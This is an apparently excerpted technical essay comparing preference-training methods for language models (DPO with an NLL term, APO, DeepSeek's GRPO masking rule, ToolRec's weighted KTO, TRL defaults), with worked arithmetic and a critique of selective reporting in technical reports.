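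An NLL term suits TeleAI's data. Each chosen response had to score at least 8 out of 10, and each rejected response came from TeleAI's own models and scored at least 2 points lower. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' warning about keeping up the probability of chosen responses that are worse than the model's own therefore applies less here. TeleAI's learning rate was a twentieth of Meta's, and one pass over the 98,273 pairs took about 384 updates. The NLL term might matter more or less under Meta's settings, even if it was crucial for TeleAI.

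### Why shared formatting tokens conflict

Chat models mark the end of a message with a special termination token, so almost every complete response ends with the same token, whether annotators chose or rejected the response. DPO raises that token's probability at the end of the chosen response and lowers it at the end of the rejected one. The shared endings in the GPT-2 sentiment task create the same conflict.

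Suppose the model gives the termination token probability $a$ after the chosen response and $b$ after the rejected one. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. If both contexts shared the same logits, DPO's equal weights would give a net push on the termination token proportional to

$$(1-a) - (1-b) = b - a$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.80$, the push is −0.15, and the model becomes less likely to stop. With the values reversed, the push is +0.15, and the model becomes more likely to stop, perhaps too early. When these tokens were in the loss, Meta saw some outputs repeat themselves at the end and others break off abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that the conflict caused these failures, and the arithmetic shows that it could cause either one.

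A formatting token at the start of both responses cannot cause this conflict, because its context is identical in both and its contribution cancels exactly from the margin. Only formatting tokens that come after the responses diverge can cause it, such as the termination token and any headers between messages. Llama 3 can send several messages in one turn, for example to call a tool and then answer the user, so Meta had more of these tokens to mask.

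If the NLL term still covers the masked tokens, the loss treats them differently in chosen and rejected responses. Meta credits the NLL term with maintaining formatting, which suggests that it does cover them. The loss would then raise the probability of the termination token in the chosen response without directly lowering it in the rejected one. Ordinary words that appear in both responses would still get conflicting updates, and they far outnumber the formatting tokens.

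### SmolLM3 and the choice between APO and DPO

SmolLM3 is an open model with 3 billion parameters that can answer directly or reason at length first. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the developers trained it with APO after supervised fine-tuning. For the reasoning mode, they took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. For the direct mode, they used an existing preference dataset.

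The developers chose APO because it was more stable and scored higher than the alternative in internal experiments, but they give no figures. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of a longer guide that Hugging Face later published on its training methods, reports that the variant was APO-zero and that it improved instruction-following scores by 15 to 20 points over the fine-tuned model. That gain reflects the whole preference stage, so DPO on the same pairs might have produced most of it.

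D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and responses from a model with 32 billion parameters are probably better than those from one with 3 billion. In their own experiment with a stronger model's answers, however, APO-zero lowered scores. The rejected responses in that experiment came from the model being trained. Hugging Face took its rejected responses from a smaller model, as Cai and colleagues did successfully for code, so the data may explain as much of SmolLM3's improvement as the loss does.

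The developers also modified the model after APO, before releasing it. Preference training had improved mathematics, coding and chat, but scores on long documents fell. The developers attributed the drop mainly to an earlier reasoning stage, and noted that the APO data was limited to 24,000 tokens. To restore those scores, they averaged several APO checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

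Other builders have kept DPO and changed the data. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on bringing academic research into open models, Geng and Lambert (2026) list SimPO, ORPO, IPO and APO as part of a "zoo" of algorithms from 2023 and 2024, then discuss what makes paired data useful. In their example, DPO on weak training data raised a model's score on school math from 76.0% to 81.5%. If a model can learn that much from the difference between two mediocre answers, a developer may gain more from choosing better pairs than from changing how the loss weights them.

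### DeepSeek-V3.2 drops some failures

DeepSeek-V3.2 has no separate stage of offline preference training. DeepSeek first distills the output of specialist models into one model, then trains it on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage of GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a rule for removing some bad answers from the update. Each answer's contribution to the GRPO objective is multiplied by

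$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } \dfrac{1}{\ell}\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage, $\ell$ is its length in tokens, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled it and $\delta$ is a threshold. The rule drops an answer only if it scored below its group's average and its tokens have since become less likely by more than $\delta$ on average. A good answer stays however far the model has moved. So does a bad answer that has become more likely, which is the kind that most needs correcting.

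For example, if $\delta = 0.1$ and the log-probability of a failed 1,000-token answer has fallen by 50, the average fall is 0.05 per token and the answer keeps its full weight. If the log-probability has fallen by 150, the average is 0.15 and the answer is removed. TOPR, which reduces a failed answer's weight as the answer becomes less likely, would have reduced the first answer's weight to $e^{-50}$. DeepSeek's rule allows much more drift before it reduces the weight, but then it removes the answer entirely.

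DeepSeek takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ directly from the software that generates answers, so the rule covers both the drift from making several updates on one batch and the small mismatch between the generating and training software.

DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while failures it would no longer produce can mislead or destabilize training. This agrees with the research on stale failures. GRPO's clipping may also contribute, because it doesn't limit the penalty on a token in a failed answer if that token has become more likely. A token that is now five times as likely gets five times the penalty. Dropping the whole answer removes these tokens too.

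The rule also shifts GRPO's balance, which otherwise gives correct and incorrect answers equal total weight, toward the correct ones. If two of eight answers are correct and the rule drops two of the six incorrect ones, the correct answers supply 60% of the remaining weight.

DeepSeek found that the rule improved stability in some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but it gives no figures for this. It also made three other changes to stabilize GRPO, and called one of them crucial, so the model's benchmark scores can't show how much the rule contributed.

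### ToolRec's test on live users

Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones, has more than 150 million monthly users. After answering a question, it suggests follow-up requests that the user can tap, such as "Clear device cache". In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write these suggestions, using KTO on records of what users tapped. They labeled a list desirable if the user tapped any suggestion in it and undesirable if the user tapped none. DPO was impractical because the logs rarely contain two lists for the same conversation.

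Clicks are noisy labels. Someone who never taps suggestions will also ignore good ones. ToolRec therefore gives each example its own weight in the KTO loss, based on two signals:

- **User signal.** This ranges from 0.75 to 1.25. Clicks count for more when they come from people who seldom click, and ignored suggestions count for more when they come from people who click often.
- **Tool signal.** Clicked suggestions that trigger a phone function get a weight between 1 and 2.25, depending on how often people use that function. Ignored ones get 0, and suggestions that don't trigger a function get 1.

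A desirable example gets the larger of the two signals, and an undesirable one gets the smaller. The table shows the results of this rule, assuming the user signal is 0.2 above or below 1.

| Suggestion | User | User signal | Tool signal | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked, general | clicks often | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Clicked, general | seldom clicks | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Clicked, most-used function | clicks often | 0.8 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
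| Ignored, general | clicks often | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignored, general | seldom clicks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ignored, any function | either | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Luo and colleagues designed the user signal partly to reduce the weight of clicks from frequent clickers and increase the weight of suggestions those users ignored. That half of the signal never takes effect, because the larger-of-two rule keeps the weight of good examples at 1 or above and the smaller-of-two rule keeps the weight of bad examples at 1 or below. ToolRec therefore only strengthens good examples and weakens bad ones.

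The main test ran for a week in April 2026, and each model received 5% of traffic. A second test the following week compared parts of the method, and each version received 2% of traffic. In the versions marked "fixed", the tool signal did not depend on how often people used the function.

| Model | Clicks, main test | Click rate, main test | Clicks, second test | Click rate, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
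| Before alignment | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | | |
| SFT | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | | |
| Ordinary KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 423,561 | 30.51% |
| KTO with user signal | | | 434,084 | 30.90% |
| KTO with fixed tool signal | | | 429,931 | 30.80% |
| KTO with user and fixed tool signals | | | 446,527 | 31.62% |
| ToolRec | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 458,334 | 32.26% |

Luo and colleagues' headline result is that ToolRec increased clicks by 4.74% over the model before alignment. Ordinary KTO accounts for about three-quarters of that gain. ToolRec increased clicks by 1.2% and click rate by 0.31 points over ordinary KTO.

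A gap of 0.31 points would be about nine standard errors if every suggestion were an independent trial. But the same people appear many times, so the true uncertainty is larger, and Luo and colleagues report no confidence intervals. In the second test, a week later, ToolRec's lead over ordinary KTO was 1.75 points, nearly six times its lead in the first, which gives an idea of how much larger the uncertainty is. Something besides the weights must have differed between the tests, such as the mix of users or the exact models. The results therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

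The second test is better evidence about the weights because its versions differ only in how they weight the data, but it doesn't isolate the value of the two signals. ToolRec never weakens a good example or strengthens a bad one, so it also raises the total weight of good examples relative to bad ones. KTO with a uniformly higher $\lambda_D$ would raise that relative weight without any information about users or tools, but neither test included such a run.

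Results by type of user give some support to the idea that ignored suggestions are unreliable labels. Among people who seldom click, the click rate was 9.39% for the model before alignment, 9.04% for ordinary KTO and 9.45% for ToolRec. Among frequent clickers, ToolRec's rate was 83.58%, slightly lower than ordinary KTO's 84.17%. ToolRec's advantage over ordinary KTO appeared where the labels were noisiest, although it only brought the click rate there back to about its level before alignment.

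Clicks are also both the training signal and the measure of success, but users may click a suggestion that doesn't help them. An AI judge rated 97.1% of suggestions relevant before alignment and 95.7% with ToolRec, in 1,000 samples from each model. The drop could be due to chance, but SFT and ordinary KTO had similar drops.

### Defaults in TRL

Most developers who fine-tune an open model start from a library's default settings. In Hugging Face's TRL, the default DPO loss gives chosen and rejected responses equal weight. The *DPO Trainer* documentation explains that developers can add an NLL term by listing the SFT loss as a second loss and giving it a weight. Developers who follow the quick-start example will therefore train without this term, which Meta and TeleAI used.

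For KTO, both constants default to 1, as Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for balanced data. For unbalanced data, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page recommends raising the weight of the rarer kind of example until the weighted ratio of good to bad examples is between 1:1 and 4:3, the same range given in an older version. The trainer does not adjust the weights automatically. The KTO paper allows ratios up to 3:2.

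The learning rates differ more than the weights. TRL's default for KTO is $10^{-6}$, and Hugging Face advises against exceeding this for most models at $\beta = 0.1$ and recommends lower rates for a smaller $\beta$. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Luo and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.01$, well above the rate Hugging Face advises, and ordinary KTO still beat SFT in their live test. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually tolerates a higher rate than training the whole model.

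TRL's KTO documentation also mentions that some users have trained successfully on only desirable or only undesirable examples. It recommends a cautious learning rate when training only on undesirable examples, which is consistent with the instability researchers have found when training only on stored failures.

### Selective reporting and copied recipes

Technical reports describe the recipe that produced the final model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published research in general because reports "only show what worked". If a team tried an NLL term and dropped it because they saw no benefit, outsiders would probably never hear about it. A list of released models that used the term therefore overstates how often it helps.

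The adopters are also not independent. TeleAI cites Meta for masking termination tokens. Pluralis trained its own reasoning model, and its *From Base to Reasoning Model* names SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 as inspiration and gives DPO and APO as examples of losses for the preference stage. When one team copies another's settings because the other's model turned out well, the copying team's success adds little evidence about any single setting.

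Each recipe also changes many things at once. Meta, TeleAI and Hugging Face averaged the parameters of several models after preference training, so no single run produced the released model's probabilities. Meta and TeleAI also collected new preference data between rounds. A low weight on bad examples might work well only with one of these additions.

Testing a preference loss takes far less compute than pretraining a model, so builders could run and publish more comparisons. Even without extra runs, they could publish how the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses changed during training. TRL records both by default, and the curves would show whether displacement occurs in models much larger than the ones researchers have tested.
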